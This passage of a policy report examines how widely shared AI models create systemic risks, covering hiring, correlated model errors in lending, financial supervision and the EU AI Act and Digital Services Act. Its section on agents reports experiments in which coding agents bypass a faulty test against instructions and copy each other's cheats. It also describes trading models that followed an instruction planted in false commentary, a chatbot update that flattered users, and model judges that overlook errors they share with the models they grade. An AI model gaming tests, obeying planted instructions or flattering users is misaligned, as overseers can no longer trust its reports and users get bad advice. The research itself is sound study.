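However, a single abrupt cut in hiring would also appear in the payroll figures as a slow, steady decline. Suppose that employers had cut their intake of 22-year-olds by a fifth in early 2023 and then left it there. Each year, one smaller year group would replace one of the four in the 22-to-25 age band, so the band would shrink by about 5% a year and would not be a full 20% smaller until 2027. The next year or two of data should help to distinguish a single cut from continuing ones. If the gap levels off, a one-off change in hiring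 is the likelier explanation, and if it keeps widening, employers must still be cutting their intake.

Application letters changed much faster. Freelancers can use a chatbot without a budget or a manager's approval. Even early models wrote so well that clients could hardly use a tailored proposal to judge a freelancer, so later releases could have little further effect.

### Young mathematicians

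Career expectations can change even faster. In 2026 AI began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, one after another. The MIT researchers Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff asked graduate students and postdocs how this had affected their plans, and published the answers at the end of October as *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that about 70% of the 268 respondents said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen since mid-July, while 9% said it had risen. About 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 76% expected more difficulty getting a permanent post.

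DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that more than half of respondents who used AI for research disliked doing so, yet over 60% paid for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription. DeepTech attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind in publishing. Each of them has a good reason to pay, but nobody's chances of getting a job improve if everyone publishes more.

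The survey has serious limits. It started as a questionnaire within one department and spread to nearly 60 institutions, so nobody knows how many people saw it and ignored it. People who were worried had more reason to answer. The question about careers also asked only whether the chance of staying in academia had gone up or down, so a respondent whose estimate had slipped from 60% to 55% counts the same as one who had given up. Leaving is common in any case. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) estimates that 53% of people leave academia at the end of their PhD and that 30% secure a permanent academic post. A follow-up in two or three years, comparing the respondents' actual careers with those of earlier students, would be far more informative.

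Still, so many people would probably not have reported a change over an ordinary summer, and the answers came in before AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. AI's growing abilities seem to have caused the shift, since universities could hardly have changed their hiring in three months. If enough students act on such fears, mathematics could run short of trained people even if no department cuts a post, and the forecast would have helped to bring about what it predicted.

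Universities also face the problem that employers had with letters. A published theorem used to show that its author could do research. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, point out that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. They want departments to rely less on papers when they hire, and more on talks, discussion and mentoring, where candidates have to show that they understand the work. This would probably restore much of the lost information, but talking properly with a candidate takes a committee much longer than reading a list of publications.

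## Many firms and agents relying on the same few models

Few organisations can afford to train a leading AI model, so most rent one from a handful of suppliers. A candidate whom one employer wrongly rejects can usually apply to another, but if both employers screen applications with the same model, the second is likely to repeat the first one's mistake. Borrowers and insurance customers could face the same problem.

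### How separate errors become simultaneous

Suppose ten banks each use a model to assess loan applications, and each model wrongly turns down 5% of good borrowers. If the models err independently, the chance that all ten turn down a given good borrower is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. If the banks all use the same model and give it the same information, the chance is 5%.

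| For 100 good borrowers who each apply to all ten banks | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals in total | 50 | 50 |
| Borrowers with at least one refusal | 40 | 5 |
| Borrowers with ten refusals | Practically none | 5 |

The shared model makes no more mistakes in total, and they affect fewer borrowers. But the five borrowers it wrongly turns down cannot get a loan from any of the ten banks, whereas the 40 wrongly turned down by separate models can go to another bank. An auditor who examined a single bank would find a 5% error rate in either case, and would have to compare the banks to see the difference.

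Updates add to the problem. If a new version of the shared model turns down 8% of good borrowers instead of 5%, the error rate rises at all ten banks on the same day, though none of them has changed anything. A bank that compared its refusal rate with its competitors' would see nothing odd, because theirs would have risen too. If each bank used a different supplier, a bad update would affect only one bank, and its refusal rate would stand out.

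An update can also repair a fault everywhere at once, as OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o partly did. Business customers can often stay on a fixed version of a model while they test the next one, but suppliers eventually retire old versions.

### How alike the models' mistakes are

Buying from different suppliers helps only if their models fail on different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this using the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so chance alone would produce a match a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

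Other researchers have also found that models make similar errors in forecasting and law. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between them was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly correlated. Among human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote did worse even though at least one of the 15 gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

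Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of AI models amounts to. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and each was wrong on roughly a third of 1,000 items. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The number of independent votes is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, this gives about 2.2. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

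These figures probably overstate the problem a little. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many items that people disagreed on, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

How often models all fail on the same question also depends on the question's form. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). At least one model was right on each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, but this is weak evidence of useful variety, because when 67 models choose among a few options, one of them is likely to be right by luck. When Chen removed the options, all the models tested failed on 12.7% of the science questions.

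Mixing suppliers brings less protection than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic for two models. If their error rates are *p* and *q* and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the chance that both err is:

*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

Two models that each err 5% of the time will both err on the same case 0.25% of the time if their errors are independent, and about 2% of the time if the correlation is 0.36. That was the average correlation between models of the same family in one of the researchers' tests. Pairing models from different families lowered it to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' judgements, that share rose slightly. The models' error rates matter as much as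 the correlation, so a bank gains little from using a second model from another family if that model is less accurate.

Kim and colleagues simulated how shared errors could affect job seekers. Twenty employers each ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a different, randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 had used the same model, their lists would have been identical and 75% of applicants would have got none.

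Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, and a shortage of interviews is only one effect of employers sharing a model. In a second simulation, where employers competed to fill their posts, sharing a model gave successful applicants more offers to choose from, so they ended up in jobs they liked better. But the best-qualified people were less likely to be hired at all.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

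AI agents can also misbehave in the same way because they copy one another. Companies increasingly have several agents work on one project and read each other's output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads among such agents. The study included 17 experiments, each with a design fixed in advance, and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round of work. The agents ran on six commercial models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

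Every agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was faulty and would reject correct code. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway, or stop and report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests. Agents that did so were reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a pass.

When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, they could open a shared file of their teammates' earlier code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, when the file was still empty and there was no teammate's cheat to copy, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this first-round cheating to one sentence in the instructions, where agents read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

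An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the file cheated anyway, apparently because the file showed them how to cheat as well as suggesting that it was allowed. Early warnings worked better than rejection. In one experiment with unmarked code, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one honest teammate had warned them, and 2 after two had. Once the automatic check had accepted a cheat, however, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

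Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing carried a mark. One agent in each network was set up to cheat in every round, and 64 to be honest. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three more rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

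That last comparison is fairly weak evidence of contagion, because Vaid did not control which agents had cheating neighbours, apart from those next to the planted cheat. The gap between 94% and 4% has the same weakness, since the cheats in those teams came from the agents themselves. Other experiments did control what agents saw. In one, adding a single accepted cheat to the file raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the model Vaid used most. When the networks worked on a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though each network again contained a planted cheat. Contagion therefore seems to depend on how tempting or easy a particular cheat is.

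The effect also depends on the model. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% in the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another team that found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. If this weakness comes and goes between versions, an update could add it to every customer's agents at once, or remove it.

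A laboratory network is good for isolating causes. Vaid could change one word in a file, keep everything else the same, and count how many more agents cheated. The results show that a model can behave well when developers test it alone but badly in a group, which is enough reason to test models in groups.

These experiments cannot show how often such cheating happens in real companies or how much harm it does. The agents had no honest way to pass the task, Vaid supplied the first cheat in most of the experiments, and four-fifths of the agents ran on one model. No person checked the work, whereas a society includes people who notice that something is wrong, complain, or have a financial interest in exposing it. Researchers would need incident reports from real workplaces to learn how common the cheating is.

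### Different data and different uses

Two firms with the same model may still behave differently, because they give it different information and ask it different questions. A mortgage lender and a car insurer could both use Claude without ever turning down the same person for the same reason. Even two lenders differ in their customers, funds and tolerance for risk. Most of the studies of shared error remove these differences by design, since they ask every model the same questions. In Kim and colleagues' study, for instance, the employers all used the same job description.

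A simulated stock market partly supports this argument but also shows its limits. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), language models traded a single share alongside traders that bought and sold at random. The researchers knew the share's true value, so they could measure how far the price strayed from it. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language models, and acting alike helped because the models were all roughly right.

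The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary in each round. It put the share's value 25 to 30% below what the data indicated and included an instruction to trade accordingly. When all the traders were language models, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did in a market of random traders. Ross and colleagues also compared seven models in 64 trading situations. More capable models traded more alike, but being from the same company made no clear difference.

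This was a toy market with one stock, and the false commentary included an instruction that the models largely followed. Ross and colleagues also think much of the similarity in how different companies' models traded arose because every trader started with the same cash and shares. Real investment firms have different holdings, so their trading would probably differ more. But they read much of the same news, and a false story could reach all of them within minutes.

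Varied data helps protect firms against shared errors of judgement, especially when they also have different sources of information. It does not protect them against an outage. If a supplier's service fails for a day, a lender and an insurer that rely on it both lose access, even if they use it for different purposes.

### What financial supervisors have begun

Financial supervisors have done more than most regulators to monitor such risks. They have long worried about bank runs and investors all selling at once, and they already collect data from the firms they oversee. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, but its recommendations are not binding.

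The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) includes a survey of its members, answered by authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Most gathered data on how firms use AI, usually through questionnaires. These were mostly voluntary and often one-offs, and their definitions of AI differed so much that the results were hard to compare. Few authorities collected data on whether AI was making firms' behaviour in markets more alike, the danger that Ross and colleagues simulated.

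The same report proposes indicators that authorities could track. The indicators for suppliers cover how badly a firm would suffer without the service, how many firms depend on the same supplier, and how easily they could switch. Dependence on a shared model is hard to measure. If ten banks bought fraud-detection software from ten companies, a questionnaire covering only the sellers would show no concentration, even if all ten products ran on the same model. In October 2025, the FSB also found that financial firms were adopting generative AI cautiously and apparently made little use of it for critical functions, though that assessment may already be out of date.

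In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers, have surveyed firms about AI several times. In their 2024 survey, 75% of firms already used it, and the three most commonly named model suppliers accounted for 44% of all those named. The two bodies also share a regime for critical third parties, meaning outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The regime could cover an AI company, but only if the Treasury designates it. A designated supplier must map what its service depends on, keep contingency plans and test how it would cope with severe disruption.

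The most ambitious plans are in *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA commissioned from one of its executive directors and published in July 2026. The review argues that supervisors cannot see these risks "firm by firm", as the example of the ten banks also suggests. If a widely used model failed, suffered a security breach or got worse, every firm that relied on it would be affected. Lenders with similar models might also withdraw from the same group of customers at once.

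Mills recommends that the FCA look for correlations between firms, map the suppliers they share, and run stress tests that show how firms' systems behave together. A test might assume that the most popular model is unavailable for two days, or that it suddenly starts to underestimate the risk of one kind of loan. The review also proposes that the FCA use its own AI agents to monitor the system continuously and flag problems, while human supervisors still decide whether to intervene.

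| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Surveys of firms' use of AI | In use in many countries, though mostly voluntary and irregular |
| FSB indicators of supplier concentration | Published in October 2025; not binding |
| FSB's 12 sound practices for firms adopting AI | Draft published for consultation in June 2026 |
| UK regime for critical third parties | In force, but only for designated suppliers |
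| Maps of shared suppliers and joint stress tests | Recommended to the FCA |
| Continuous supervision with AI agents | Recommended to the FCA |

The FCA's board has to decide which recommendations to adopt. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA's immediate plans were to review within three to six months which activities it should regulate, and to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. Neither plan is a stress test. The FSB's draft practices, as described in Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026), cover how each firm governs its own AI, so they could improve every firm's choices without revealing that all the firms had chosen the same supplier.

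International attention has since turned partly to computer security. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, warned G20 finance ministers and central bankers about the cyber risks of the most advanced models. He asked authorities to support safe release and deployment, and asked firms to make sure that their critical suppliers could withstand disruption (FSB, 2026).

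Reed, a law professor, and five student researchers argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) that regulators should go further and place duties on AI suppliers themselves. They point out that a developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how a bank will use it, and that the bank may not know those weaknesses. Microsoft, which sells AI services to banks, helped to fund the research, though this conclusion hardly favours the company.

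Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked the errors they shared as correct. An FCA agent that ran on the same model as the banks' systems could miss their mistakes for the same reason. This matters less where there is a clear rule to check against. Vaid's reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it judged and still caught nearly all of their cheating.

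As a partial remedy, Gorbett and colleagues suggest checking whether two models contradict themselves in the same way. For example, a supervisor could ask both models whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. If both models say yes to both questions, the supervisor can prove that they share an error without knowing any arithmetic, because the two answers can't both be true. In the researchers' tests, as many as 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove at least 11% false. It misses errors when both models are wrong but consistent.

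Rapid releases make this monitoring harder. Mills counted more than 20 new leading models between the start of the review in late 2025 and its publication in July 2026. An annual survey can record which supplier a bank uses, but not which of that year's models the bank was running when customers began to complain. If firms reported the date of every model change, supervisors could check whether errors at several banks began to rise on the same day.

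## The European Union's systemic-risk rules

Financial supervisors can ask a bank which AI model it uses, but they rarely have any power over the company that made it. The European Union gave itself that power in its AI Act, adopted in 2024, which places duties on the developers of the most capable models. Its Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, covers online services with very large audiences. Both laws require companies to look for "systemic risks", but they use the term differently. OpenAI comes under both because it develops models and runs ChatGPT.

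### Which risks and models the AI Act covers

Article 3(65) of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, part of an online edition of the law, defines a systemic risk by three features:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
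- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from a model's developer, through the firms that build products on it, to their customers.

The definition can include unintended effects if they were reasonably foreseeable or have already begun. Its opening words are more restrictive because they refer to high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. A harm that ordinary models cause just as easily may therefore fall outside the law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

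Abilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses computing power as a substitute. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model should be exempt. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has very many users. GPT-4o probably passed the threshold, though OpenAI has not published the figure. A company that adapts someone else's model takes on the developer's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

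Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. These duties apply from 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves the details open, so the Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code of practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. The chairs of its safety chapter call the code "a voluntary tool" in a statement on the Future of Life Institute site. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company that does not sign must still obey the Act but can use other means to show that it complies.

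The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires developers to always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

The developer must also search for other risks, and the code suggests considering areas such as public mental health, economic security and democratic processes. Under the code, a risk is more likely to count as systemic if, for example, it grows with a model's abilities or reach, sets off other harms, or allows a few people to cause disproportionate damage. Two other characteristics bear directly on rapid iteration. The harm may have "high velocity", meaning that it can arise faster than anyone can respond, or it may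 be difficult or impossible to reverse.

Harms that spread quickly are often easier to reverse than those that develop slowly. A faulty default setting can reach hundreds of millions of people in a day, but the company can withdraw it almost as fast. A shortage of experienced accountants would take a decade to appear and another to repair. Under the rules, speed is a consideration rather than a requirement, so a developer may treat a slow harm as systemic, but a team looking mainly for sudden disasters could easily omit it.

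For each risk on its list, the developer describes how the harm could occur, evaluates the model and compares the result with the level of risk it has defined as acceptable. It may release the model only if the risk is acceptable. The code suggests that evaluators will usually need at least 20 business days. The developer explains its reasoning in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

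After release, the developer must keep monitoring the model. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, providing reporting channels, watching social media for patterns of use and supporting independent research. This is the closest the code comes to an ongoing study of social effects. However, companies are largely free to choose among these methods, and user feedback can be as limited as thumbs-up ratings.

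Measure 7.6 of the code requires the developer to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Those grounds could include further training that has materially changed the model's abilities or tendencies, a change in how people use it, or a serious incident. If the developer is deliberately changing the model, it must finish a full assessment and update the report before releasing the new version. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

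One of these exceptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. The comparison covers each risk separately and relies on quick benchmarks and known differences between the models. The exemption mainly spares the developer the six-monthly update and outside evaluation; the developer must still assess a new model's risks. Without such an exemption, a company would have to hire outside evaluators for every cheaper and slightly faster version of a model they had just examined.

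When something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm. It runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment

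These deadlines suit harms that happen on a particular day. Emotional dependence usually builds up too gradually for that.

### What the Digital Services Act adds

The DSA applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population, regardless of how advanced their technology is. Under Article 34, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services every year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

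The DSA lists four groups of systemic risk rather than giving a general definition: illegal content; damage to fundamental rights; damage to elections, public debate and public security; and gender-based violence and damage to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. A company must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds and pay for an independent audit each year. It must also give approved researchers access to data that could help them study the risks or judge whether the company's remedies are adequate. Researchers apply through a national regulator, which decides whether they and their project qualify.

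On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first generative AI service covered by these rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Only Google Search and Bing were already in that category. The Commission reasoned in its press release that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" because it answers users' questions partly by searching the web.

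OpenAI has to publish the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search features, averaged over six months.

| Six months ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | About 120 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The user figures are all OpenAI's own counts and leave out people who only chat. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives the two earliest. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* cites the 120 million that OpenAI announced in October 2025. The Commission based its decision on the figure of 159.1 million, and Search Engine Journal gives the period it covers. The latest figure comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

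The Commission was slow to act on these figures. In October 2025, OpenAI reported 120 million users, more than twice the threshold. The Commission hoped to decide in the first quarter of 2026, but the designation came five months after that quarter ended. OpenAI has four months from the designation to comply, so the extra duties will start about 14 months after it reported its figures. In that time, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether.

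Sources give different compliance dates. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December, which is effectively the same deadline. A summary in MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, but that is only three months after the designation and is probably a mistake.

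It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Conversations in which people confide in a chatbot often involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision does not appear to separate the product's functions. They also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages, which suggests a narrow reading. But Article 34 also covers systems related to a service, and they think the chat function is arguably one. The same model writes the answers with or without a web search, so it would be odd to examine its conversational style only when it searches.

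### The April 2025 update under both laws

The strictest rules of the AI Act and the DSA did not apply when OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update. The AI Act's duties for model developers took effect three months later, in August 2025, and ChatGPT search was just below the DSA's user threshold. Developers of models already on the market had another two years to comply with the AI Act. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* dates enforcement for those models from 2027. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT about 18 months before that enforcement date.

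Suppose OpenAI prepared the same update in February 2027 for a newer model that both laws covered. The update would not count as a new model, because the Commission's guidelines treat further training by the same developer as part of the original model's life. OpenAI would therefore assess under Measure 7.6 whether the change undermined its case for accepting the model's risks.

The update was further training that changed one of the model's tendencies, so it resembles one of the code's examples. But the change has to be material, and OpenAI had expected it to be fairly subtle. It also has to affect a risk on the developer's list, and none of the four compulsory risks clearly includes flattery. Harmful manipulation comes closest, but it refers to strategic distortion, and a chatbot isn't being strategic when it praises a bad business plan because users like praise. Unless OpenAI had already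 listed a risk to mental health or personal judgement, it could reasonably have concluded that no new assessment was necessary.

The "similarly safe or safer" test would probably not have helped. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, so a quick comparison with the previous version would have shown nothing alarming. Such a comparison also misses any fault the two versions share, and the previous version was also too flattering.

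If OpenAI had listed flattery as a systemic risk, the outcome could have been different. Under the code, appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a developer can conclusively rule out the risk with a less advanced method. Anthropic already had a test for sycophancy, so OpenAI would have struggled to justify having none. OpenAI would also have had to finish assessing the risk before the release.

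OpenAI would have had time for the suggested evaluation, which takes 20 business days, because it was updating GPT-4o about every ten weeks, or 50 business days. A similar assessment for every release would be far harder at the pace Google reached in the autumn of 2026, when it released a model about every nine business days. Google would have to evaluate several models at once or rely heavily on the exemption.

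Under the code, new uses are one reason to update a report. More people were already asking ChatGPT for personal advice, so a company that took this change seriously might have reviewed the model's effects on its users even before anyone proposed the April update.

The DSA explicitly names mental well-being, so OpenAI could not leave it off its list of risks. But the law requires an assessment before release only for "functionalities" likely to have a critical impact, and it does not define a critical impact. A new version of a model that makes an existing chatbot more agreeable may not count as a functionality. The extended memory that OpenAI introduced in the same month is a stronger candidate, because it was plainly a new function and could make people more attached to the chatbot.

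Even if the update did not require its own assessment, the yearly one would still apply. A five-day fault could begin and end between two yearly assessments. The milder flattery that continued until GPT-5 was much more likely to appear in one, and an auditor could then ask what OpenAI had done about it.

So neither law would reliably have stopped the update. The AI Act's effect depends largely on whether the company had thought of the risk beforehand. The DSA lists the risk, but the company might not have to look for it until after releasing the update. Users would probably still have been the first to notice the problem, within hours.

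### Whether the definitions are too narrow

EU law treats systemic risk more narrowly than Darius and colleagues do. The AI Act bases it on how capable a model is, while the DSA bases it on how many people use a service. The table applies both laws to the effects in earlier sections.

| Effect | AI Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and emotional dependence | Doubtful, because less advanced models can cause them too | Covered, if chat counts as part of the service |
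| Backlogs of software flaws | Cyberattacks are covered, but maintainers' workload hardly fits | Not among the listed harms |
| Fewer first jobs | Possibly a risk to economic security, but hard to trace to a model | Not among the listed harms |
| Many lenders making the same error | Fits well if they share one advanced model | Outside ChatGPT's search service |
| Cheating that spreads among agents | Partly covered, as a possible loss of control | Outside ChatGPT's search service |

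The AI Act's requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is the hardest to satisfy. Conlon and Schwardmann, for example, saw no sign that newer models were more sycophantic than older ones, so a lawyer could argue that sycophancy has little to do with advanced capabilities. Yet ChatGPT's enormous audience turned this common fault into a possible risk to society. The Act mentions reach only as one way a risk can affect the market, and the risk must still be linked to capabilities.

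This limit is defensible. If the AI Act made developers answer for every large social change their models contributed to, they would have to forecast the job market with every release. They would probably do it badly, because they know far more about their models' abilities than about employers' hiring plans. The DSA's list is also practical, because an auditor can check a company's risk assessment against it item by item and see what is missing. However, its drafters had social media and search engines in mind, and the list leaves out any risks they did not think of.

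Many of the effects in the table come from several companies at once. In hiring, for example, hundreds of firms may be using models from several suppliers, and each supplier could truthfully report that its model had made little difference. Assessments of individual models or services cannot measure their combined effect, so a regulator would have to do that itself or pay someone else to.

Critics also object that rules of this kind treat risk as linear and predictable. They say regulators imagine a chain from a model's ability, through its use, to a harm, and assume that blocking one link is enough. Paz makes this objection to fixed risk classes, but it seems to apply to the code as well, because a developer describes how a risk could come about and then tests whether the model could cause it. This method works well for questions such as whether a model could help somebody make a weapon,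 but less well for emotional dependence, which develops over months, differs between people and may grow when a company tries to make its chatbot kinder.

The criticism is only partly fair to the EU's rules for models. Unlike fixed risk classes, the code requires monitoring throughout a model's life, and it allows for new uses that can invalidate an old assessment. Its main weakness seems to be that the developer usually decides whether something important has changed. OpenAI had the complaints, conversation logs and expert testers it needed to spot the April problem in advance, but it still released the update. Measure 7.6 would not have required it to interpret that evidence differently.

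### What the rules can still achieve

The strongest argument for the rules is that they require a company to document its risk decisions and show them to a regulator. In April 2025, OpenAI could weigh good A/B results against a few testers' unease without explaining its choice to anyone. Under the code, a developer whose assessment covered flattery would have to state in its Model Report why it considered the risk acceptable. The developer could still be wrong, but the AI Office could use the report to challenge it, and testers would have a formal process for raising doubts.

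The DSA could also give researchers much better evidence. If OpenAI assigned users at random in its A/B test of the sycophantic model, the test was an experiment much closer to normal use than a study in which volunteers talk to a specially built chatbot for a few minutes. An approved researcher with access to such data could compare how long people in each group used the chatbot, how often they came back at night, or how often they asked whether to leave a partner. Outsiders have not been able to make such comparisons so far.

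Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, is already using the right of access to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. But getting data can be slow. According to PPC Land, researchers had sent Germany's regulator eight applications by the end of 2025 and withdrawn six of them. Private conversations are more sensitive than clicks on news stories, so OpenAI will probably contest some requests on privacy grounds, and it will sometimes have a good case.

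The burden on companies is mostly staff time and delay. Four weeks of evaluation is short compared with the months a large developer spends training a major model. The burden is heavier for minor updates, so a company could combine many changes into a few big releases. It would then need fewer assessments, but faults would be harder to trace, as the April update showed.

### The position in December 2026

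| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act duties for the most advanced models | Apply since 2 August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, or from August 2027 for models released before August 2025 |
| Code of Practice | In use since 2025; voluntary |
| AI Act rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
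| AI Act rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| DSA's additional duties for ChatGPT | Due by January 2027 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, introduced the two postponements. It cites delays in technical standards and national authorities, and a heavier compliance burden than expected. The postponements directly affect some of the cases above. For example, an employer that rejects applicants using the same model as its competitors will not face the full high-risk rules for another year.

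The amendment left the definition of systemic risk and the duties of model developers unchanged, but removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity through a formal legal act. According to its preamble, codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a company complies with the law. Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

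The amendment also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for applying the AI Act to AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large platform or search engine, including ChatGPT. The AI Office will start from the risk assessment and audit required by the DSA, though it can still investigate later. This should spare OpenAI some duplicate work. It also makes the uncertain status of the chat function more important, because a narrow DSA assessment would give the AI Office a poor starting point.

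One safeguard for companies could weaken this arrangement. According to the amendment's preamble, authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. An official who found signs of a serious flaw in ChatGPT's DSA assessment might have to request the same evidence again under the AI Act. The rule protects companies from accidentally incriminating themselves, but it causes delays, and a model may be out of use before the company answers the second request.

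Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information from developers, require access to their models and order a recall. The maximum fine under the DSA is 6% of turnover.

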